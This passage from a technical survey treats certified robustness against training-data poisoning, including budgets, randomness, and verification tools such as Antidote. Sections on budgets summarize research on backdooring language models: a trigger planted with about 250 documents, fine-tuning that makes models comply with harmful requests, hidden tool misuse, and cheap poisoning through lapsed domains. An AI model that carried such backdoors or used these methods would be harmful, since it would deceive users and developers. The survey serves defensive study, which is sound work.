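If the clean flip distance is greater than 2b, an attacker with b changes cannot alter the prediction, and the flip distance on the poisoned data is still greater than b, so the prediction remains robust at b. If the clean flip distance is greater than b but no greater than 2b, the attacker still cannot alter the prediction but may be able to destroy its robustness at b. If that happens, the defender has the right label but cannot prove that the attacker left it unchanged.

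Both cases occur at the bank with b = 1. The applicant whose five nearest records are all defaults has a flip distance of 3, which is greater than 2, so his refusal remains robust to one more change after an attacker adds or removes any single record. Another applicant's nearest record shows a repaid loan, and the next four are defaults. Inserting two "repaid" records would reverse the vote, so the flip distance is 2. After the attacker inserts one, the vote is three to two for default and the refusal stands, but it is no longer robust at 1 because one more insertion would reverse it.

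This result is about the flip distance, and a certified radius can fall by more. Most methods certify a radius smaller than the flip distance, and a radius that is close to the flip distance on the clean data may be well below it on the poisoned data.

The argument also requires a measure of change that is the same in both directions. It works if the attack and the certificate are both measured in replacements, or both in label changes, but not if the attacker adds examples and the defender checks removals. With the 100 examples of class A around x, the flip distance under removals is at least 100. If the attacker inserts an A example at x and a B example right beside it, the prediction is still A, but deleting the new A example changes it to B, so two insertions have reduced that distance to 1.

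Bounded feature changes also need a correction. An attacker who moves a feature by ε twice can move it by 2ε in total, so the second round of changes may take the data outside the bounded set around the original data.

### Unreliable data without an attacker

The backward reading also applies when nobody meant harm, because Δ(T) can contain any versions of the data that are plausible given how they were collected. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, define such a set as the smallest one that contains every conceivable alternative to the data. If a scale is accurate to five grams, each recorded weight may differ by up to five grams. If a survey missed up to 20 members of a minority, the set contains the data with up to 20 more of them added.

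In Meyer and colleagues' main example, a company wants to set a new employee's pay with a model trained on current salaries, but it suspects that women are underpaid by up to $10,000 each. The model predicts $73,000. Depending on how much each woman's salary is raised in the training data, up to that limit, the prediction ranges from $68,000 to $83,000. Because the prediction is an amount, Meyer and colleagues don't require it to stay exactly the same. They call it ε-robust if no plausible training set moves it by more than ε.

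The direction is easy to get wrong even without an attacker. Meyer and colleagues mention that men on dating sites add half an inch to their height on average, with a spread of 0.88 inches. A man who reports a height h is therefore probably shorter than h, and a rough 95% range for his true height is h − 2.26 to h + 1.26 inches. They give h − 1.26 to h + 2.26, which is the forward set (the heights that a man whose true height is h would report), but the problem needs the backward set.

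They also measured how many predictions are robust, meaning that no set of wrong labels up to a given size could change them. Their learner fits a linear model by least squares, so the score of x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The worst case for k wrong labels is therefore easy to find, because it comes from changing the k labels that move the score furthest towards the other class. When 1% of the labels could be wrong, 61.3% of predictions about mortgage approvals were robust, as were 50.7% of predictions about whether a person earned more than $50,000. At 0.1%, the figures were 93.9% and 91.1%.

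These figures allow an error in any label, and they change a great deal when only certain errors are allowed. In the income data, no prediction was robust when any 12% of the labels could be wrong. When the only possible errors were Black people wrongly recorded as low earners, more than 95% of predictions were robust. When they were White people wrongly recorded as high earners, a little over 60% were. Much of this difference arises because fewer than 2% of the records were of Black people, so fewer than 2% of the labels could be wrong in that case, whereas more than 80% of the records were of White people. "Black workers are underpaid" and "White workers are overpaid" could both describe the same pay gap, yet they lead to very different conclusions about which predictions to trust. Meyer and colleagues say that there is no single right choice of which errors to allow, and that people who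 know the subject should help to make it.

Database researchers reached nearly the same definition while studying data with blank fields. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, give every incomplete record a list of possible values. Choosing one value for each record produces a complete training set, which they call a *possible world*. A prediction is *certain* if the learner gives x the same label in every possible world. All the incomplete records may vary at once, so there is no budget n, and the training labels are assumed to be correct. There is also no original prediction L(T)(x) to compare with, because the learner may be unable to train on data with blanks.

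Suppose one of the bank's records is missing its income value. The value filled in can move that record into or out of the five records nearest an applicant, which changes at most one vote. A refusal based on five defaults therefore stands whatever the missing income is, but one based on three defaults and two repaid loans might depend on it.

With ten incomplete records and five possible values for each, there are almost ten million possible worlds. For a nearest-neighbour learner with two labels, only two of them need to be checked. In the first, every repaid record is as close to x as its possible values allow and every defaulted record is as far away as possible, which shows whether "repaid" can win. The second does the reverse for "defaulted". If only one label can win, the prediction is certain. Karlaš and colleagues show that the time this check takes grows only with the number of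 records times the number of values per record.

A prediction is certain if it stays the same whichever listed values are used to fill in the missing data. Nobody needs to track down the missing values for the sake of such a prediction, so checking for certainty helps decide which data are worth cleaning. This assumes that the true value is always on the list. If a borrower's real income is $90,000 and the list stops at $80,000, a certain prediction can still change when somebody fills in the real income.

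## How the size of the admissible set is chosen

A budget rests on the same kind of assumption as that list of incomes. In an example from Drews and colleagues, somebody suspects that an attacker contributed ten training points. The number ten comes from that suspicion, and the proof does not confirm it. A certificate at a budget of ten removals shows only that if the clean training set is within ten removals of the data in hand, a model trained on it gives x the same label.

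No certificate can verify that the attacker stayed within the assumed budget. Suppose an attacker wrote ten of the bank's 10,000 records in one scenario and 500 in another, and the final records are identical. A method that uses only the records, the learner and the application has to return the same certificate in both scenarios, even if the budget covers ten records but not 500. Evidence for the budget therefore has to come from how the records reached the bank. A method can postpone the choice of budget by reporting a certified radius, but users still have to compare that radius with an estimate of what an attacker could have done.

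### Evidence for a budget

The most direct evidence for a budget is a limit on how much one contributor can supply. If the bank accepts at most 40 records from each broker and believes at most two brokers are dishonest, it can justify a budget of 80 records. This works only if an attacker can't easily pose as several contributors. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker may pose as many users, and that an attacker can always post more when a company scrapes its data from the internet.

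For scraped data, one can at least measure how much of a source strangers can write to. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this for comment sections, using 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text for many language models. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. In simulations on stored copies, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training text. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in a recent training collection. The comparison is rough because Wikipedia's share is measured after filtering. The filters also remove many ordinary pages, so comments could probably reach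 more than 0.13% of the finished collection.

The bank can estimate the number of wrong labels with an audit. Suppose it phones the borrowers behind 200 randomly chosen records and finds two false labels. The best estimate is 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 labels, but at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as about 3.1%, or 310 labels. The choice between these figures matters because the share of robust predictions can fall sharply as the possible error rate rises, as it did in Meyer and colleagues' mortgage data.

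An audit is also a poor way to justify a very small budget. If an attacker has planted ten false labels, a check of 200 records misses all of them about 82% of the time. To be 95% sure that no more than ten labels are false, the bank would have to check about 2,400 records and find no false labels.

The length of an attacker's access can also help set the size. If somebody had a clerk's password for 15 working days and the account can enter 50 records a day, he could have entered at most 750. This limit is of little use to the bank if the account can also edit old records.

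All of these arguments assume that the attacker is an outsider. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this assumption in backdoor research, which has mostly studied attackers who poison 5% of the data or less. An outsider has to stay unnoticed by the company that builds the model, the paper explains, but a malicious company could poison all of its own data. A customer who distrusts the company therefore has no reason to assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned.

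### A count or a share

For one training set, a count and a share are interchangeable, so two removals out of thirteen points are the same as removing about 15%. As the data grow, a fixed share covers more records, since 1% is 100 records out of 10,000 but 10,000 out of a million. A share suits an attacker whose reach grows with the data, such as a group that makes up a fixed part of all contributors, while a count suits one person with limited time and money.

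Researchers studying language models had often expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of the training set's size, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, but some of the smaller models got half or double that. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

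The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and write normally without it. Souly and colleagues measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text looks improbable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, no attack succeeded. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

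They also varied the share of poisoned examples directly, from 0.1% to 5%, in an attack meant to make a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true in *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training that follows the main one, where the attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

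The main experiment suggests that, for a prompt containing the trigger, the flip distance under additions was at most about 250 documents, regardless of how much clean text was in the training set. A fixed share of the training tokens is therefore an odd budget when the training set grows. At 0.001% of the tokens, an attacker on the smallest model gets about 70 documents of average length, fewer than the 100 that failed. On the largest model, the attacker gets about 1,500, six times the 250 that succeeded.

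A budget has to reflect how much data an attacker can control, but the figure of 250 measures how much an attacker needed. That figure also isn't a general threshold. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows, and they left open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

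Later work suggests that they do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden misuse of software tools in a model with 4 billion parameters. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harmful action by an AI agent after clean follow-up training. Using 2,500 poisoned documents affected only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% when poison made up 0.1% of the data. Each level was tested in a single run.

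It is also unclear how model size matters after that follow-up training. Hu and colleagues found stronger effects in larger models at a fixed poisoned share. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of it, with about 40% of the effect remaining at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. Both results may well be right, because the two behaviours are very different.

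The poisoned share of the training data seems the better unit when the concern is damage to a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. If C and a stay fixed, adding clean text reduces this damage by lowering ε, although it did little against the planted behaviours. The fitted values of C and a changed with model size and training time, so this is only a rough rule.

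### The price of a small share

Controlling a small share of a dataset taken from the web used to be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the images afresh. Some addresses belonged to domains (website names) whose registration had lapsed, and anyone who bought such a domain could change the images. At July 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains to count downloads but served no images from them, and they found no evidence that anybody had used this attack.

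They also estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, which is what most people use when they train on it. They thought the real figure would be lower because the estimate doesn't account for blocks on suspicious users or edit rate limits. On the other hand, it allows only one attempt per article.

Since then, the maintainers of six datasets have published *cryptographic hashes*, short fingerprints that no longer match if an image changes in any way, and Carlini and colleagues added a check to the most popular download tool. The check protects users who run it from new images inserted by someone who buys a lapsed domain. However, it also rejects many images. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and the mismatches include harmless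 changes such as resizing. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the study came without hashes. Hashes also don't protect against material that was already malicious when the maintainer collected it, as in the comment sections that Graf and colleagues examined.

### Counting sources and months

The buyer who spends $60 is a single attacker but controls 41,000 images, so a budget can count sources instead of examples. Each example is tagged with its source, and the admissible set contains every training set that can be made by removing some or all of the examples from at most k sources.

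Suppose twelve brokers supplied the bank's 10,000 records, and the largest supplied 3,000. A budget of one broker then allows up to 3,000 removals. Suppose also that an applicant's 40 nearest records are all defaults, with at most 30 from any one broker, and the next three are repaid loans. Removing any one broker's records leaves at least ten of the 40 defaults, so the five nearest records are still defaults and the refusal is robust at this budget. It is not robust at a budget of 38 records from any brokers, because removing 38 of the defaults leaves two defaults and three repaid loans as the five nearest records.

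This works only if the broker added his false records to the genuine ones. If he replaced genuine records, the admissible set has to contain every possible version of the records he replaced. Some versions include three repaid loans identical to the application, which would reverse the vote.

The unit must also be hard for an attacker to multiply. Someone who buys lapsed domains can own fifty of them, so a budget of one domain would badly underestimate that attacker. Time is harder to multiply, and Wang and Feizi use it to define two budgets. Each example carries the date it became available, and they assume that an attacker cannot set these dates directly. The *earliness* of an attack is the time from the oldest example the attacker inserted or removed to the end of data collection. Its *duration* is the time from the oldest such example to the newest.

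If collection ends in month 71 and the attacker tampered with months 60 to 62, the earliness is 71 − 60 + 1 = 12 months and the duration is 62 − 60 + 1 = 3 months. For an earliness budget of τ months, the admissible set contains every training set that matches T outside the last τ months. For a duration budget of τ months, it contains every training set that matches T outside some run of τ consecutive months. In either case, the attacker can insert and remove any number of examples within those τ months.

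Wang and Feizi tried this on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, about 2,703 a month. In one version, their learner trains one classifier on each of the latest 24 months and sorts a new headline into one of 41 categories by majority vote. Tampering with one month can change only that month's vote. If 18 classifiers vote for "politics" and six for "travel", tampering with five months can narrow the lead to no less than 13 to 11. Those five months contain about 13,500 headlines on average, and an attacker could replace all of them without changing the prediction.

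The method could certify a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months before the end of collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The task itself was hard, since a single classifier trained on the latest month classified only 54.09% of headlines correctly.

A certificate against recent attacks depends on trustworthy dates. Someone who buys the lapsed domain hosting an image can change the image years after it entered the list. If the dataset dates the image by its listing, the poisoned image looks old and the certificate does not cover it. Checking the hash would expose the change.

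### Budgets that are too small or too large

At a budget of zero, the admissible set contains only T and every prediction is robust. A nonzero budget can be just as useless if it is smaller than the number of records the attacker controls. Suppose a broker invents 13 defaults that closely resemble an applicant, and all the genuine records near her show repaid loans. Any ten removals leave at least three of the invented defaults, which still hold a majority of the five votes, so a certificate that her refusal is robust to ten removals is correct. But removing all 13 would restore the clean training set and give her the loan. The certificate doesn't cover that set, so it doesn't show whether the broker caused her refusal.

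A budget can also be so large that no proof of robustness is possible. Suppose T leads the learner to label x "defaulted", while some other training set S would lead it to label x "repaid". If Δ(T) contains S, the prediction is not robust. Deleting all of T and inserting all of S takes at most |T| + |S| changes, where the bars stand for the number of examples, so the flip distance in symmetric difference is at most |T| + |S|. The prediction can be robust at every budget only if no training set would lead the learner to label x "repaid".

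An attacker can change most learners' predictions long before that point. At the five-neighbour bank, replacing any three records with copies of the application labelled "repaid" reverses any refusal, including the one that withstood 37 removals. With 24 monthly votes, an attacker who tampers with 13 of the months can overturn even a unanimous prediction if they can make each of those months' classifiers predict the same wrong category.

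A useful budget must be at least as large as what the attacker controls and smaller than the flip distance, but sometimes no budget meets both conditions. If a dishonest broker could have replaced three of the bank's records, the bank cannot certify any prediction of its five-nearest-neighbour model against him. It has to reduce his control, for instance by confirming his records with the borrowers before training, or switch to a learner that is less sensitive to three records.

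## Learners that depend on chance, order or other inputs

The definition of a robust prediction assumes a deterministic learner. The bank's five-neighbour rule is deterministic once it includes a fixed way to choose between equally distant records. Neural network training usually isn't deterministic, because the parameters start at random values and the examples are randomly shuffled into small groups, or *mini-batches*. The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, adjusts the parameters after each mini-batch. A number called the *seed* initialises the computer's random-number generator and so determines the starting values and the shuffling.

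If the bank trains twice on the same 10,000 records with different random seeds, one run may predict "repaid" for an applicant near the boundary and the other "defaulted". Her prediction then fails the definition even at a budget of zero, with no records poisoned.

### Which label has to stay the same

Let Lᵣ be the learner with its seed fixed at r. Lᵣ is deterministic, so the original definition applies and requires that Lᵣ(T')(x) = Lᵣ(T)(x) for every T' in Δ(T). A certificate for Lᵣ covers the classifier that the bank trained, but not those that other seeds would have produced.

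A much stronger requirement is that Lᵣ(T')(x) equals the same label y for every seed r and every T' in Δ(T). Anyone who retrains on any admissible set then gets y, whatever the seed. Few neural networks are likely to meet this requirement, because a single unusual seed is enough to violate it.

One can also require only that the learner's most probable label for x, over the seeds, be the same for every T' in Δ(T). Rose and Oprea (2026) take this approach in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They replace a randomized learner with its average over its randomness and fix a rule for ties, which makes the result a deterministic function of the data.

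Suppose training on T gives x the label A in 90% of runs and B in the rest, and the worst admissible poisoning reduces A's share to 60%. A is still the most probable label, so the prediction is robust in this last sense. But if the bank trains once and uses the resulting model, the poisoning raises the chance that x is labelled B from 10% to 40%. It also raises the chance that two independent runs on the same data give x different labels, from 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

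The same prediction fails the every-seed requirement even without poisoning, since 10% of the runs already give B. Whether it passes with a fixed seed depends on the seed. If A's share drops from 90% to 60%, the label changes for at least 30% of seeds and at most 50%. The maximum occurs when 40% switch from A to B and 10% from B to A.

A guarantee about the most probable label is therefore of little use to someone who relies on a single run. It is more useful to a bank that trains many classifiers with different seeds and takes a majority vote. On the poisoned data, one run gives A 60% of the time, while a majority vote of 101 runs gives A about 98% of the time.

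### Whether the attacker knows the seed

Gao and colleagues consider two attackers. The default attacker knows the learner's randomness r and can choose the poisoned training set T' to suit it, so its success is the worst case over T' for a given r. The weak attacker has to choose T' before the learner draws fresh randomness, so its success is the worst case over T' of an average over r.

Knowing a learner's random seed can help an attacker a great deal. One learner in the paper trains only on a random sample of √(m/b) of its m examples, where b is the attacker's budget. With 10,000 records and a budget of four replacements, it trains on 50 records. An attacker who doesn't know which 50 has at most a 2% chance of getting even one false record into the sample, but one who knows the seed can put all four there. That is enough to reverse any refusal if the bank applies its five-neighbour rule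 to the sample.

Gao and colleagues prove that this learner still has a low error rate against the weak attacker, but they get no certificates for its individual predictions. They do get certificates for another learner, which takes a vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, and these certificates hold even if the attacker knows the randomness. In general, a certificate for a fixed seed holds against an attacker who knows that seed, because it covers every training set the attacker could choose.

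A bank can assume the weak attacker if it draws a new seed after it has stopped accepting records, because nobody could have chosen false records to suit that seed. If it retrains every month with the seed written in its published code, however, an attacker can run the same training himself and test his records until they work.

### The order of the examples

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, so its guarantees apply to one random seed. It assumes the attacker knows both, along with the network's architecture and its parameters at every step, but can influence training only by changing the data in the permitted ways. Earlier methods for certifying gradient-based training, including *Abstract Gradient Training*, make the same assumptions.

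A certificate for replacements that take the original record's place and leave the others where they were doesn't extend to deletions or insertions, even at a budget of one. Suppose the bank trains on 100 batches of 100 records. If an attacker replaces record 37, one record in the first batch changes and the other 99 batches stay the same, although the network's parameters may already differ when it reaches them. If he deletes record 37 instead, every batch changes, because record 101 moves into the first batch, record 201 into the second, and so on, leaving the last batch with only 99 records. If the learner shuffles the records first, the same seed may put the remaining 9,999 in an order unrelated to that of the original 10,000.

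A budget of changed examples doesn't cover an attacker who changes only the order of the training data, because it counts that as zero changes. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports one such attack that reduced the accuracy of a network trained in batches of 32 from about 90.5% to 10.6%, although in another setting the loss was only 1.6 percentage points. An attacker who only contributes data may have no control over the order, but somebody with access to the training software might.

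Gao and colleagues let every attacker reorder the data as well as make the changes his budget allows. This rules out dividing the data for a vote by giving the first 100 records to one classifier, the next 100 to another, and so on, because moving the first record to the end of the list would change every block. Gao and colleagues instead use a *hash function* with a random key, which computes a record's group from its contents. Identical records would otherwise all land in the same group, so the function also uses whether a record is the first copy, the second or a later one. Reordering the list then leaves every group unchanged.

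Levine and Feizi remove the dependence on order. They define a classifier as a deterministic function of the input and an unordered set of training examples, so their neural networks must satisfy that definition. Their learner also divides the data into groups with a hash function and takes a vote. Before training on a group of images, it sorts them by pixel values and then by label, and sets the random seed to the group's number. If two classes tie in the final vote, the lower-numbered class wins, and the certificate accounts for this rule.

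Even with sorting, an inserted image shifts the images that come after it in the same group, which may change that group's classifier completely. The proof still holds because it assumes the affected classifier could vote for any class. Levine and Feizi can therefore certify predictions against insertions and deletions without working out how a change in order affects a network, whereas the mixed-integer method must track training step by step and needs every example to stay in the same position.

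The certificates would have been just as valid if Levine and Feizi had used the same seed for every group, but the choice affects accuracy. In one test on handwritten digits with 3,000 classifiers, the vote was right 93.90% of the time with different seeds and 91.60% with a shared one. Levine and Feizi suggest that a shared seed crops the training images in the same random pattern for every classifier, so that more classifiers make the same mistakes.

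### Chance in training and error in counting votes

Guarantees about the most probable label usually involve two probabilities. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) studies a learner that trains each classifier on a small random sample of the data. Because the sample is random, and training on it may be too, each label has some probability of being predicted for x. The paper's ideal classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

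These probabilities can't be computed exactly in practice, because 60,000 training images give about 10¹⁴³ possible samples of 30. Jia and colleagues therefore train 1,000 classifiers, count their votes and calculate bounds on the true probabilities. The bounds can be wrong if the 1,000 samples are unrepresentative. In their main experiments, the chance that this leads to even one wrong certificate among 10,000 test images is at most 0.001.

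Suppose 900 of the 1,000 classifiers vote for A. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability of A is then at least 0.86. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, this lower bound rises to 0.89. Training more classifiers makes the estimate more precise, but the learner is just as random, and about one run in ten will still give B. The 99.9% is the confidence in the lower bound, not the share of retrained classifiers that would predict A.

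The certificate also applies to the ideal classifier, while the user sees only a vote among finitely many runs. If poisoning reduces A's probability to 0.51, the ideal prediction is still A, but A would fail to win a majority of 1,000 new runs about 27% of the time. Jia and colleagues handle such close votes by abstaining when the lower bound for the leading label isn't above the upper bound for the runner-up.

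The error rate of 0.001 holds only if the random samples don't depend on the data. An attacker who knew in advance which records the 1,000 samples would contain could put his false records where the samples would include them most often, and the vote might then be a poor estimate of the true probabilities. Levine and Feizi avoid this estimation error because they define their learner as the vote of a fixed number of deterministic classifiers and count every vote.

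### Parts that the proof holds constant

Even a deterministic learner can include more than its proof covers. Before the main training starts, somebody may have used the same data to choose settings, remove odd records or compute useful features. Let c(T) be a part built this way, and let L(T, c) be the rest of the training when it uses part c. If a proof holds the part constant, it shows that

L(T', c(T))(x) = L(T, c(T))(x) for every T' in Δ(T).

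But training on T' would also have produced a different part, so the definition requires L(T', c(T'))(x) = L(T, c(T))(x).

The difference matters for nearest-neighbour learners that use the training data to choose K, the number of voters. They usually do this by *cross-validation*, which divides the training data into groups and tests each candidate K on each group in turn, drawing neighbours from the other groups. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* illustrates an "indirect influence", in which a poisoned example that isn't among the three nearest to x changes the label by changing K from 3 to 5. At the bank, an applicant's three nearest records might show two defaults and one repaid loan, and the next two might show repaid loans. She would be refused at K = 3 and approved at K = 5, so a false record about a borrower very unlike her could change the decision by changing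 K.

The paper calls the nearest-neighbour certificates that Jia, Liu and colleagues published in 2020 unsound for this reason. That seems right if the learner tunes K on the training data. If the bank chose K = 5 without looking at the data, the certificates are correct. Cross-validation divides the data at random, so a learner that uses it to tune K also needs one of the repairs for chance.

Choosing a seed can also be a form of tuning. Suppose the bank trains with ten seeds and keeps the classifier that does best on some test records. A fixed-seed proof for that classifier doesn't cover this procedure, because different training records might have led the bank to choose a different seed.

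Data cleaning can spread the effect of one record to every classifier in a vote. Suppose the bank drops every record whose income is more than three standard deviations from the average, then divides the rest among 24 classifiers. An attacker adds one record with an income of $10 billion. The filter drops it, but the record has already raised the standard deviation to about $100 million, so the filter keeps the genuine outliers it would otherwise have removed. Those outliers may go to any of the 24 classifiers, so a proof that one false record affects only one vote no longer holds. Levine and Feizi found a similar problem in code they were adapting, which rescaled small training subsets with constants computed from the full training set. They corrected it by computing the constants separately for each subset.

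Their own learner for label changes deliberately shares a much larger part across its classifiers. It trains a *feature extractor*, a network that turns each image into a list of useful numbers, on all the training images without their labels. Each classifier in the vote then learns from these features and the labels in its own group. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 classifiers, each group has only 50 labels, and the vote is right 89.02% of the time, compared with 44.52% when each classifier learns from its own 50 images alone.

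The guarantee is sound for Flipₙ(T), because changing labels cannot affect an extractor that never uses them. But one inserted or altered image might change the extractor, and with it every vote. The learner also forms the groups by sorting all the images and dealing them out in turn, so an inserted image that sorts first moves every other image into the next group.

A part trained on outside data is different, because no change to T can affect it. Jia and colleagues improved their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs, and they explicitly assume that nobody has poisoned that network. Here c is the same for every T' in Δ(T), so the proof is valid for changes to the CIFAR-10 images but not for changes to ImageNet. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that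 attackers can poison pre-training data as well as fine-tuning data.

The two sets of data can also overlap without the user knowing. Suppose the bank buys a credit score from an agency and includes it in each borrower's record. If the agency trained its score on records from the same brokers, a dishonest broker's false records reach the bank both as training examples and through the scores in everybody else's records. Removing his records from T undoes only the first effect, so a certificate against their removal doesn't show that the applicant would have got the same answer without him.

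## Proving the property for an existing learner

If the bank wants to keep its present learner, the most direct way to prove that a prediction is robust is to train on every set in Δ(T) and compare the labels for x. This method is *sound*, meaning that every prediction it certifies is robust, and *complete*, meaning that it certifies every robust prediction. With 1,000 records, it takes 1,001 training runs to allow for one removal and about 500,000 to allow for two.

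Training a tree for every possible set of ten removals would take more than eight million years, even at a billion trees a second. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) face the same problem in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* when they look for the ten most damaging labels to change.

Practical methods therefore analyze many training sets together. To keep the computation manageable, most of them also include some outcomes that no admissible set would produce. They remain sound, because a label that holds across all the included outcomes also holds for every admissible set. But an extra outcome can block the proof even when the prediction is robust, so these methods are incomplete.

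### Many training sets in one pair

Drews and colleagues built Antidote for decision trees. It uses *abstract interpretation*, a technique from program verification that runs a program on a description of many possible inputs at once. Here the program is the tree learner, and the description is a pair (T, n), which stands for T and every set made by removing up to n of its examples. For the thirteen points on a line, (T, 2) stands for all 92 admissible training sets.

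Antidote doesn't build whole trees. An input follows a single path from the top of a tree to a leaf, and only the splits on that path affect its label, so Antidote works out only where x could go. Starting from (T, n), it repeats two steps until it reaches the tree's maximum depth:

1. For each possible split, it computes an interval that contains every score the split could have after up to n removals. It keeps every split that could be the best, and discards a split only if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of some other split.
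2. For each split it keeps, it discards the training examples that fall on the other side from x. The budget stays at n, because all n removals might have been on x's side.

At the leaf, Antidote computes an interval for each label's share of the remaining examples. If one label's lowest possible share is above every other label's highest possible share, x gets that label no matter which examples were removed, and Antidote certifies the prediction.

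In the simplified account that Drews and colleagues give of the thirteen points, the cut at 10 remains a best cut whichever two points are missing. Input 5 goes left, where there are seven white points and two black ones. The white share there ranges from 5/7, if two white points are removed, to 1, if both black points are removed. The black share is at most 2/7, so input 5 is classified as white in every case.

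This last step can easily lose precision. After up to two removals, the left side has five to seven white points and seven to nine points in total. Interval division divides the smallest white count by the largest total, giving 5/9 as the lowest white share. But five white points remain only if both removals were white, which leaves seven points in total, so the true lowest share is 5/7. The looser bound is harmless here because 5/9 is still above 2/7, the highest black share. With up to four removals from the same nine points, however, interval division would give white at least 3/9 and black at most 2/5. These ranges overlap, even though at least three white points and at most two black points always remain.

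Antidote avoids this particular error by computing each share from the least favourable examples that could remain. It still uses ordinary interval arithmetic for the scores of the splits, and that turns out to be too coarse for the thirteen points. After any two removals, the cut at 10 really scores at most 28/9, about 3.1, and the cut at 4 scores at least 4, so the cut at 4 is never the best. The score is the size of each side multiplied by its impurity, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels' shares p. For the left side of the cut at 10, interval arithmetic combines the largest size, 9, with the largest value of every factor:

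9 × (1 × 2/7 + 2/7 × 1) = 36/7, or about 5.1.

By similar arithmetic, the score of the cut at 4 could be as low as 1.3. Under the published rules, Antidote would therefore have to keep that cut, which puts input 5 on a side with four white and four black points. Neither colour is certain to have the majority there, so Antidote would not certify input 5, even though removing any three points would not change its label. The intervals are wide here because two removals are a large share of thirteen points, and they are much narrower when the training set has thousands.

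When Antidote keeps several splits, it can either follow each one separately or merge the results into one pair. Merging saves time but can greatly increase the budget. In an example from Drews and colleagues, two splits leave two groups of five points that share one point, each with a budget of one removal. The merged pair has nine points and needs a budget of five to cover either group with one point missing.

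### What Antidote could prove

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on trees with one to four levels of splits and on training sets of 120 to 13,007 examples. The largest task was telling handwritten ones from sevens, which they tried on 100 test images. With two levels of splits, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 at a budget of 64 removals, about 0.5% of the training data. These proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets.

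For one image of a seven, the method produced a certificate at a budget of 192 in about 90 seconds. Checking this by retraining would have taken about 10⁴³² runs. Because the certificate covers removals, it shows that if an attacker had inserted up to 192 of the 13,007 training examples, those insertions did not change the label.

Running time depends heavily on the depth of the tree. On a version of the images with only black and white pixels, following the splits separately at a budget of 64 took 0.3 seconds on average with one level and 933 seconds with four. With three levels, this approach certified 52 images in about 32 seconds each, while merging took 0.7 seconds but certified only 15. Shades of grey make the problem much harder because they allow many more possible splits. With grey pixels and three levels, following the splits separately always exceeded the one-hour limit, even at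 a budget of 0.05% of the data.

### Linear classifiers and changed labels

An exact answer can be hard to compute even for linear classifiers, which are simpler than trees in many ways. Gupta and colleagues considered an attacker who changes training labels to get a chosen label for x, and proved that deciding whether fewer than κ changes are enough is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a fast method for always finding one would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, and decades of research have found none.

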